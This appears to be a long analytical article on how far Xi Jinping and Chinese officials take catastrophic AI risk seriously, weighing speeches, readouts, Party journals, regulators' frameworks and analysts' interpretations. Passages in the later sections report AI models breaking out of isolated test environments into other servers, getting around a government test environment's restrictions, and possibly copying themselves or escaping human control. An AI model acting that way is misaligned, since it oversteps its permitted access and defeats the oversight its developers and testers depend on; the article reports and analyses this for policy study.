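# Does Xi Jinping take catastrophic AI risk seriously? The evidence and how analysts read it

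## How outsiders judge what Xi thinks about AI, and the record up to early 2025

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012 and has been China's president since 2013. In that time, China has become the chief rival of the United States in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some leading computer scientists, including Chinese ones, warn that such models could cause mass harm or even human extinction, through misuse or by escaping human control. How seriously Xi takes this catastrophic risk affects how China regulates its AI developers and whether Beijing and Washington could agree on limits.

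Xi has said more about the risks of AI over time. In 2018 he gave them two sentences in a long speech about development. By July 2026 he was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by advocates at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But Xi gives no interviews on AI, so analysts have to infer his view from speeches, readouts (the official summaries of closed meetings), Party journals and regulators' papers, and they disagree about what he thinks. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Colville asked Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, what the top leaders understand about AI. Sheehan answered that "we don't really know".

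### What each kind of source can show

| Source, in order of authority | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the Party's Central Committee | What the leadership as a whole has committed itself to | Which leader wanted a clause, and why |
| Xi's speeches, and readouts of his remarks | What Xi wants officials or foreign governments to hear | What he privately believes |
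| Official study guides, and Party organs such as the theory journal *Qiushi* and the *People's Daily* | How Party members should understand a decision | Whether Xi holds each opinion in them |
| Plans, rules and standards from ministries and regulators | What the state is doing about a risk | Whether the matter ever reached Xi |
| Statements by scientists and advisers | Which warnings circulate near the leadership | Whether any leader accepts them |

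The Central Committee's full meetings, called plenums, set the direction for the whole government, and Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, counts their documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. Xi's own remarks carry slightly less authority as policy but are more direct evidence of his views. His fullest remarks on AI come from Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the Party's two dozen top leaders and Xi then gives instructions.

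These sessions are too carefully prepared to show Xi learning something. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, Party functionaries choose the lecturer and revise the text until it fits the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. One professor said that his 2013 lecture took more than three months to prepare. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says the sessions' purposes include sending signals to lower officials, forging consensus and building the leaders' image. So a readout is good evidence of what Xi wants officials to act on, but much weaker evidence of what worries him. Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the readout of a later session did not mention advanced AI. She left open whether the Politburo was not thinking about it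 or did not want to show outsiders that it was.

### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Most foreign readers read even Xi's words in translation. On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. Most of the readout is about growth. Xi compared AI to the lead goose of a flock, pulling the rest of industry behind it, and wanted AI's core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Risk comes up near the end, in a paragraph on public services, smart cities and policing, where he told officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, to safeguard the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), or "safe/secure, reliable and controllable".

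*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In 2018 DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, translated a Chinese phrase containing the word as "secure, reliable, and controllable". In a later DigiChina forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, translated the same phrase as "safe, reliable, and controllable". An English reader who sees "secure" thinks of a state guarding its networks and its political order, but one who sees "safe" thinks of engineers making sure that a machine does no harm.

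"Controllable" is also hard to interpret. In the compound *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), it means free from dependence on foreigners. CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a translated Party guide, applies the compound to the supply of chips, machine tools and basic software. Elsewhere, "controllable" can mean that the authorities can control what a system publishes, that hackers cannot take it over, or that people can correct and stop the machine. A single text can use the word in two senses, as does the readout of the April 2025 study session, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Only the sense that people can correct and stop the machine comes close to "loss of control" (失控), the Chinese term for AI systems acting outside human control.

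The phrase has to be read in context, and the context in 2018 suggests that it did not refer to catastrophic risk. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judges that leaders who used it in those years meant national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of AI systems. The readout supports his view, since Xi mentioned no accidents, weapons or runaway machines. Later Chinese texts show similar priorities. Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, examined four of them: an academic article on ChatGPT, a think-tank white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science and technology, and the report of a cabinet meeting. Arcesati found that online information and network security were top concerns in the white paper. Creemers concluded from all four that managing risk was a top priority, particularly for undesirable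 content and national security.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Less ambiguous language came in October 2023, when Xi announced a short statement of principles in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), begins by citing "unpredictable risks" and declaring that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity". It also calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". As Sheehan points out, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology had put nearly the same words into a set of ethical norms in September 2021. Those norms were soft law from one ministry, whereas Xi announced the 2023 initiative himself.

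The Initiative also objects to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and to "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. Days later China's ambassador had it circulated to the General Assembly, where it appears as the United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). A leader could have issued this text out of worry about runaway machines or to win allies against American chip controls.

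Sheehan has the same difficulty interpreting China's next step. In November 2023 a vice minister attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed its declaration on frontier AI risks. The declaration was not binding, and Chinese officials had often complained that others might shut them out of global rule-making, so they had reason to sign regardless of what they thought of the danger. Xi applied the principle of human control more specifically in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden agreed that it should extend to nuclear weapons.

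### The Third Plenum and its study guide

Texts for a domestic audience are less open to the charge of diplomacy, and the most important of them is the decision of the Third Plenum of July 2024, which set out some 300 reforms for completion by 2029. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* found AI in four places in the decision, including a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg (2024) reported the same clause as a plan for an "AI security supervision system". The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security". The Party's own translators chose "safety" here, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that official English versions of some earlier documents used "security". Their choice shows how the Party wants foreigners to read the clause, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the Chinese.

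Sheehan's stronger evidence is where the clause appears. It is in a section on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. Generative AI has a separate line in the part on managing the internet and public opinion. He concludes that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to the public, not politically awkward chatbot answers. The argument is convincing about chatbots, but it is weaker against the narrower reading that the clause is about cybersecurity, because the same sentence includes a promise to strengthen cybersecurity.

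The official study materials, which Xi co-edited with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, gave more detail. According to Ng, they call for forward-looking prevention and for minimizing the risks, and they refer approvingly to the European Union's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American safety standards. Concordia AI reports that, according to the materials, development must not come at the expense of safety. Xi's credit as an editor shows that he endorsed the volume, but not that he wrote the passage on AI or gave it much thought.

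Other commentary was mixed. Sheehan found an official explainer that covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but did not explicitly mention frontier risks. He also found an opinion article in the *People's Daily* that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models. The China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese political language, took the decision as clear proof that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. That seems right, but it was still uncertain which dangers the Party had in mind, as Sheehan said.

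China's leadership still classed AI as a public safety risk in early 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a Politburo session on public safety on 28 February 2025, at which Xi placed AI risks beside natural disasters, industrial accidents and unsafe food. A revised national emergency plan from the same week lists AI among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. A month earlier, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. None of these statements described a machine escaping control, but by including AI in its emergency planning, the government was treating it as something that could kill people.

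### Sheehan's case that views were changing

The newest evidence in Sheehan's August 2024 article was the Plenum clause, and most of the rest came from scientists. Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most mental work. He and his co-authors argued that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that the outcome would be catastrophic unless people had prepared countermeasures. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more senior figures spoke up, and technical work followed. Concordia AI counted about seven Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. The rate held steady during 2024, however, which may mean interest had levelled off.

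Sheehan argued that this concern had started among elite scientists and was gaining some influence among policymakers. A month later he told Colville that the Party had mostly used *anquan* in AI to refer to ideology, political stability and content, but over the previous year had begun to use the term in ways closer to the Western idea of catastrophic risk.

He qualified the argument heavily. China's leaders, he wrote, were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and their advisers often repeated an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Neither government trusted the other, and he thought binding agreements on frontier AI were unlikely. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) later described a longer pattern in which control and growth have competed since 2017, with the balance shifting according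 to how China viewed its own technological and economic strength. On that account, the increased talk of safety in 2024 could fade once leaders felt they were losing the race.

### How scientists' warnings could reach Xi

Academics have more say in policy in China than in America, where company executives dominate the debate. The most prominent Chinese academic who warns about AI is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In October 2023 Yao helped to convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists. They wrote in a joint statement, quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, both signed Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' *Managing extreme AI risks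 amid rapid progress* (2024), a paper in *Science* that warns of an irreversible loss of human control.

Xi has written to Yao to congratulate him on 20 years of work in China. ChinaTalk reads the letter and the choice of Gao as a lecturer as signs that Xi's preferred experts tend to be worried about AI risk. This is weak evidence, since Yao had trained a generation of Chinese computer scientists, which is reason enough for a letter. Gao's paper came three years after his lecture, and in 2024 he was describing artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Sheehan, who thinks Yao is among the scientists the government listens to most, told Colville that "we have to infer" whether Yao's message gets through.

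Xue's possible influence is easier to trace. He has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, and he chaired the committee that wrote human control into the 2021 ethical norms. Two years later the phrase appeared in Xi's Initiative. In this case at least, an expert's wording seems to have reached the leadership, though it is unclear what Xi himself thought of it.

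Sheehan wrote in his 2024 article that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, would be a stronger signal than any statement. Six months later, in February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris AI Action Summit and presented it as such a counterpart. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) draw on dozens of interviews and credit the association's creation to a small group with good connections abroad and in government, including Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two think tanks under the industry ministry. Its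 listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Its main job is to represent China in talks abroad, and it also advises the government. Some members test models independently, but the association itself had shown few signs of taking on that work. It therefore passed Sheehan's test mostly in name. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim to government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. They suspect that Beijing backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

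ChinaTalk says only that CnAISDA "may" have influenced Xi. It points to his speech at the April 2025 study session, where he asked for early warning of AI risks. ChinaTalk thinks this resembles a paper that CnAISDA handed out in Paris, which proposed warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence. But Wagner and Zhou, in DigiChina's forum, found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 emergency plan. Xi's drafters could have taken the idea from either of those without hearing from CnAISDA.

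## What Xi said in 2025 and 2026, and how analysts read it

Xi gave his April 2025 instructions at the second Politburo study session on AI, a few months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek impressed the industry with its new models. His other main statement on AI risk is his keynote on 17 July 2026 at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The government published the whole keynote, but only a readout of the April remarks is public, so some of the apparent change between the two may come from what officials chose to publish.

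### Two sentences on risk in April 2025

CSET's translation of the readout gives Xi's remarks in six paragraphs. The first four, about three-quarters of his reported words, are about growth, including chips, data, computing power, tax policy and AI lessons in schools. The fifth, about an eighth of the words, is about risk and has two sentences. Xi first said that AI brings an unprecedented opportunity but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He then told officials to speed up laws, regulations and ethical standards, to build systems for monitoring the technology, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies, and to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The sixth paragraph is about helping poorer countries and writing global rules.

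In DigiChina's forum on the session, Wagner and Zhou write that high-level documents often cover safety in a sentence or two, and they find it unusual that this readout gives it an entire paragraph. But that paragraph is only two sentences long, the same number Xi gave to risk in 2018.

The wording changed more than the length. According to Wagner and Zhou, China's leaders had never called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, and Singer describes the phrase as Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Singer's description seems fair, because although the 2023 Initiative referred to "unpredictable risks", it was addressed to foreign governments, while in April 2025 Xi was instructing his own officials. But he also called the opportunities unprecedented, so the word doesn't show which matters more to him.

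Singer also drew two inferences that are harder to defend. He thought such concrete instructions meant that new regulation was imminent. Wagner and Zhou were less sure, because China's standards bodies already had detailed work plans and a signal from Xi might not speed them up. In January 2026 Xi again told officials to build monitoring, warning and emergency systems, this time for new technologies in general, which suggests that the work was far from finished. Singer also believes that Xi's drafters took his description of AI as a "global public good" from statements such as the one from the International Dialogue on AI Safety's 2024 meeting in Venice. But CSET translates the phrase as "international public good", and Xi used the same expression in his 2026 keynote to describe the plans and initiatives that China offers other countries. It is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, so the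 drafters need not have got it from scientists.

Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's policy. Xi did not name a technology or describe a scenario. Chinese rules at the time dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, although standards bodies and national security experts had begun to refer to more advanced risks, including existential ones. Wagner and Zhou therefore considered it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed frontier risks. Of all the 2025 readings, theirs stays closest to Xi's words and has held up best.

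Other contributors paid more attention to the rest of the readout. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks it confirms a strategy in which the state supports AI but relies on the market for breakthroughs. In her view, China expects to win by using AI across its economy rather than by racing towards artificial general intelligence. If she is right, Xi had less reason in 2025 to think about machines that might escape control, because he was not aiming to build them. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks China's leaders see falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and he reads Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a direct response to American controls. The share of the readout given to each topic supports both views, but it shows only Xi's order of priorities, and a leader can want growth most and still worry about catastrophe.

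Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support artificial general intelligence, as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She disputes a common assumption that the Party would forbid it for fear of losing control of it. Her main evidence is Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in research. This is weak evidence, because Chinese officials use that term for everything from factory upgrades to administrative law. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, attributes the urgency of the session to economic and geopolitical pressures that governments everywhere face.

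Toner was struck by how little had changed. Xi acknowledged rapid progress, but the readout has nothing about generative AI, large language models (the systems behind chatbots), reasoning models, agents, general-purpose AI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the areas that were booming. These observations are accurate, and they make it hard to argue that Xi was thinking specifically about frontier AI. But Toner was relying on the absence of these topics from a summary, and two speeches in 2026 showed how much such summaries can leave out.

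### What officials cut from the summaries

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. In the readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi warns only to "guard against related risks". About four months later *Qiushi* published the speech itself, Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). In that version Xi repeated his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and listed technology out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data as new kinds of risk that officials should prepare for.

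Xi did not tie the warning to AI. The industries he listed include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion and brain–computer interfaces, and AI appears only as "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines. A listener could just as easily have taken the warning to be about engineered microbes. The warning is also only one clause in the last of five points. The other four, which the newsletter Sinocism published in English as Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), cover planning, research, companies and finance. In them, Xi demands "extraordinary measures" to master technologies that foreigners can withhold. Even so, he raised loss of control in a closed Politburo meeting, where he had no foreign audience to impress.

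Something similar happened on 8 July 2026, when Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. His sixth and last point was about ethics and security. In Tracking People's Daily's translation, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, he said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was "becoming increasingly apparent". The official readout, CCTV News' *习近平出席国家科学技术奖励大会*, includes the point about ethics and security but omits the "double-edged sword" remark and doesn't mention AI in that passage.

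The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), saw a shift in Xi's tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xi's wording supports this reading, because an effect that is becoming apparent has already begun. But he didn't say what was going wrong. The remedies he listed were ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, risk monitoring, and better protection for critical facilities. None of these specifically concerns machines escaping control.

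In both cases officials cut Xi's sharpest words about risk from the summary. He may therefore have said more about risk in April 2025 than the readout reports, so Toner's list of missing terms is weaker evidence than it appears. The cuts also count a little against analysts who see growing alarm, because the officials evidently did not think these words were the main message.

### The keynote in Shanghai

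Xi's speech at the 2026 WAIC was his first there in person, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's forum on the conference. Much of his audience was foreign. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists speeches by the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general. The conference coincided with the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China proposed.

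Early in the speech Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He then made four points, the second about risk. In the bilingual text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he urged countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), those that arise within a system and those that follow from its use. In the rest of that paragraph, he again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeated the 2023 demand that AI stay "always under human control". He ended with a complaint about countries that overstretch the idea of national security, presumably a reference to American export controls.

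Xi returned to risk near the end of the speech, when he called on his listeners to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The foreign ministry's English summary omits this passage, but it appears in the bilingual text and in the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *Full text* (2026). The Chinese is slightly stronger: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. But Xi did not say who might lose control of what. *Shikong* (失控) is also an everyday word for a situation that gets out of hand, and he could have meant that regulators might fail to keep up. His earlier line about human control makes the technical meaning, that humans lose control of AI, more likely.

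Elsewhere, the English gives a stronger assurance about safety than the Chinese. Xi said in Chinese that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), but in the official English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

Safety takes up about an eighth of the speech's English text, the same share as in April 2025. Growth takes up much less than it did then, and diplomacy takes up more. About a third of the speech covers cultural diversity, global rules, WAICO and offers to other countries, such as 5,000 training places for people from the developing world.

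### How analysts read the new wording

The keynote contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control that is specifically about AI. Arcesati finds this more interesting than the usual talk of "controllable" AI, but she does not conclude that he worries about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. She sees one hint of that worry in the phrase "inherent risks", which could refer to flaws in a model's design, though such flaws also include a tendency to invent facts. She also cites an essay that *Qiushi* ran the day before the speech, in which human control also includes preserving people's own judgement and power, which they could lose even if AI systems followed every instruction.

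Toner found that Party language in 2025 was much the same as before, despite the changes in technology. The keynote's warning about losing control of AI is a real addition, but Xi did not say what kind of AI he meant. He still did not mention language models, agents, general-purpose AI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, although agents were the theme of the conference. The full text is public, so this time the omissions cannot be the result of summarizing.

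Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, heard more practical talk in the smaller sessions. Speakers discussed whether agents should have legal status and liability, whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers so they can be monitored, and how to adapt data-protection rules to agents. If those sessions are representative, many of the officials and companies that have to interpret Xi's words see control as a matter of identification and liability.

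Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Part of her evidence is that risk featured prominently in the keynote. She writes that in the past, leaders tended to leave safety to the end or mention it as a formality.

| Date and main audience | Where risk comes | Sharpest wording | What the official summary kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Politburo | Fifth of six paragraphs | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Only the summary is public |
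| January 2026, Politburo | Last of five points | Technology out of control | "Guard against related risks" |
| 8 July 2026, Chinese scientists and officials | Last of six points | "Double-edged sword" effect "increasingly apparent" | Ethics and security, without the sword |
| 17 July 2026, foreign leaders and the Chinese public | Second of four points, and again near the end | "Forestall loss of control" | "Always under human control" |

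Her observation is right about Shanghai. At home, however, Xi was still leaving risk until last only nine days earlier.

Lu gives two reasons for the shift. Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged behind, but that is harder now that they are approaching the frontier. China also wants to lead on AI governance and win foreign markets, so it has reason to show that it shares other people's worries. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for binding "red lines" on AI in 2025. Lu does not say how much of the shift is strategic or opportunistic. A bid for credibility would explain why Xi gave risk more prominence for a foreign audience and why the official English version is firmer than the Chinese, but not why he had raised loss of control with the Politburo almost six months earlier.

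Costigan, by now an editor at DigiChina, also thinks the speech was for foreigners, but mainly for governments of countries without frontier AI companies. She believes China's promises of access and respect for other cultures matter to those governments, though she doubts that Beijing would show that respect to Taiwan, which is building its own language model. Training places and shared technology would more obviously appeal to such governments than a warning about loss of control, so the diplomatic reading explains that warning less well than it explains most of the speech.

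Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects practical consequences, probably more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. But she thinks Xi still puts development and stability first, and his backing for open source supports her view. A company cannot take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download, and Schaefer notes that this becomes riskier as models grow more powerful. Training costs are also pushing companies towards closed models that they can charge for. Xi nonetheless urged countries to "encourage open source". Schaefer attributes this to China's rare chance to make the rest of the world depend on its technology while the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives.

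Xi's support for open release is good evidence that catastrophic risk has not become his main concern, since a leader who most feared losing control of frontier AI would be unlikely to promote it without conditions. It is weaker evidence against a more moderate worry, because he did not say that the most capable models should be open. Arcesati cites media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models. She writes that even this would be ambiguous, because the motive could be alignment risk or a fear that Chinese know-how will leak abroad.

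## What Party journals, security officials and regulators said and did

Officials under Xi have strong reasons to act on what he wants, so if he is worried about catastrophic AI risk, that should show up in what they write and what they make companies do. They do write about the risk, and some did so before he did. But they have imposed few binding requirements on the companies that build frontier AI.

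### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese regulators described the risk of AI escaping human control nearly two years before Xi's speech in Shanghai. In September 2024 a national standards committee issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a list of AI risks and countermeasures, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

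Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that all this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence. It also introduced a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later described the principle's purpose as guarding against threats to human survival and development, which makes it hard to read *anquan* as censorship or network security.

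Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat version 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards that reflects the views of technical experts and policy advisers. They see in it growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. Version 2.0 also covers the danger that terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

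Version 3.0 came out in September 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke 2026), a Bloomberg column, quotes its warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend". The drafters called for vigilance about whether this trend could take AI beyond human control. A later column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke 2026), says version 3.0 "adds" loss of control, but earlier versions had included the scenario since 2024. The change seems to be that the earlier drafters described what a future AI might do, while the drafters of version 3.0 think the acceleration has already begun. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, notes that version 3.0 also recognises biological risks.

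No version of the Framework is legally binding on companies; it guides the people who write standards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC also uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The Framework is good evidence that Chinese experts and regulators consider loss of control serious enough to plan for, but it doesn't show that the top leadership agrees.

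### Party commentary after the Shanghai speech

Two days after Xi's keynote, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary on his remarks about risk, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Its reporters explained his "inherent and secondary risks" as problems of technology ethics, data security and regulation, such as biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of personal data. This counts against Arcesati's suggestion that "inherent risks" hints at a worry about alignment. But the reporters also wrote that China was working to stop AI from getting out of control and harming human wellbeing, so they did not think Xi was talking only about bias and privacy.

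A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), went further. It discussed OpenAI's recent disclosure that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into another company's servers. The writer, using the name Zhong Yan, explained the incident much as a Western safety researcher might. Zhong wrote that the models bore no malice and were only removing obstacles to their task, and that an AI can combine hundreds of harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined. Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the objection from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people see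 loss of control as a real risk.

Zhong then blamed the United States, arguing that its policy leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, and that the incident showed the result. Zhong also criticized the European Union, saying its strict rules hold back innovation. Zhong opposed refusing to develop or use AI, but wanted companies to add guardrails and set clear limits on what agents may decide.

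Zhong may sincerely believe in the risk while using it to criticize Washington, but the criticism lets readers assume that the problem is American. The Straits Times reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

### Who said "fearmongering"

American warnings grew louder in September. On 10 September a Chinese news site carried a *Global Times* report, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026*, about three researchers at the American company Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. State media could evidently pass on such warnings, and the official reaction became hostile only after 12 September, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. In it he also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China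 and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

The word "fearmongering" came from Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, at a press briefing on 14 September. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report (Castillo and Chan, 2026), says he was answering a question about Amodei's essay. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve no one's interest, in Xinhua's English wording (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

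Thorbecke later wrote that Chinese officials "publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering", which is more than Guo said. Amodei had warned about runaway AI and had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and Guo's word could refer to either warning. In the reported remarks, Guo did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he passed up an easy chance to say that China shared the concern and spoke instead about open and inclusive development.

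### The security minister's list

The day before Guo's briefing, Chen Yixin, who heads China's civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen's essay covers six risks in this order:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread rumours and threaten political security.
2. Models that find software flaws quickly could make cyberattacks cheaper and more powerful.
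3. Foreign spies could gather more data, and careless Chinese users could leak it through foreign AI products.
4. Some countries could use export controls and closed technology to monopolise AI.
5. Biased algorithms, "poisoned" data and unclear liability could disrupt the way China governs its society.
6. AI could transform warfare.

None of the six is about a machine escaping control. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, notes that Chen does not mention human extinction and identifies social stability as his top concern. Chen's term is "political security", which for him includes the security of China's political system and ideology. Lee adds that Chen feared a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown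 technology, but did not propose slowing down.

An intelligence chief would probably rank subversion, hacking and spying first whatever Xi thought, so Chen's ranking is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the leadership's. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks that puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. A large attack on that infrastructure could cause mass harm, so Chen was describing a catastrophic risk, though he was more worried about people misusing the models than about the models themselves.

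### "Intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi*'s 22nd issue of 2026, published on 16 November. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) is an essay about why countries find it hard to govern AI together. In a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, Qing lists deepfakes of politicians, criminals who used AI to attack city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons and algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a war. Qing then describes as "more alarming still" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

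Qing lists the survival risk last, but the opening words mark it as the worst item. It also fits the essay's earlier argument that advanced agents are starting to improve themselves in ways that older tests cannot predict. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst". The translation matters little here, because Qing spells out the consequence. Xi had left "loss of control" vague, but Qing describes the scenario that Western researchers worry about, in which a machine with its own goals threatens human survival.

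Qing's remedies are much milder than the warning:

- Countries should develop and share tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and spot deepfakes.
- Each country should choose its own way of regulating AI, leaving industry room to experiment but setting safety "red lines" that no one may cross.
- Richer countries should give poorer ones computing power and training.
- Governments should build trust on less sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

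Qing also repeats Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and human control. But the essay proposes no slowdown and no limits on what companies may train, and it doesn't explain where the red lines should go. Starting with disaster relief would delay talks about the danger that Qing finds most alarming. Qing blames American export controls and "small circles" for the lack of trust that makes joint risk assessment difficult.

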